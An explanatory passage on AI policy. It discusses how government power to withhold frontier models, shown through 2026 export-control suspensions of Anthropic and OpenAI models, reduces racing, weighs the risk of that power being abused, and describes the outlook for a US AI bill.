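A government that can hold back a model reduces the incentive to race, because a company gains nothing by rushing to finish a model it isn't allowed to use or sell. The US government has already done this without a new law. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Because the government restricted both companies, neither could use the other's delay to take the lead for long.

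An agency that could block training runs could also use that power to punish a critic or favor a friend. The administration that held back these models had also tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor for refusing a contract term. If an agency kept its reasons secret, a company would have trouble proving the abuse. Amodei therefore asks for a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

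Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would need Trump's signature unless Congress could override a veto. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.
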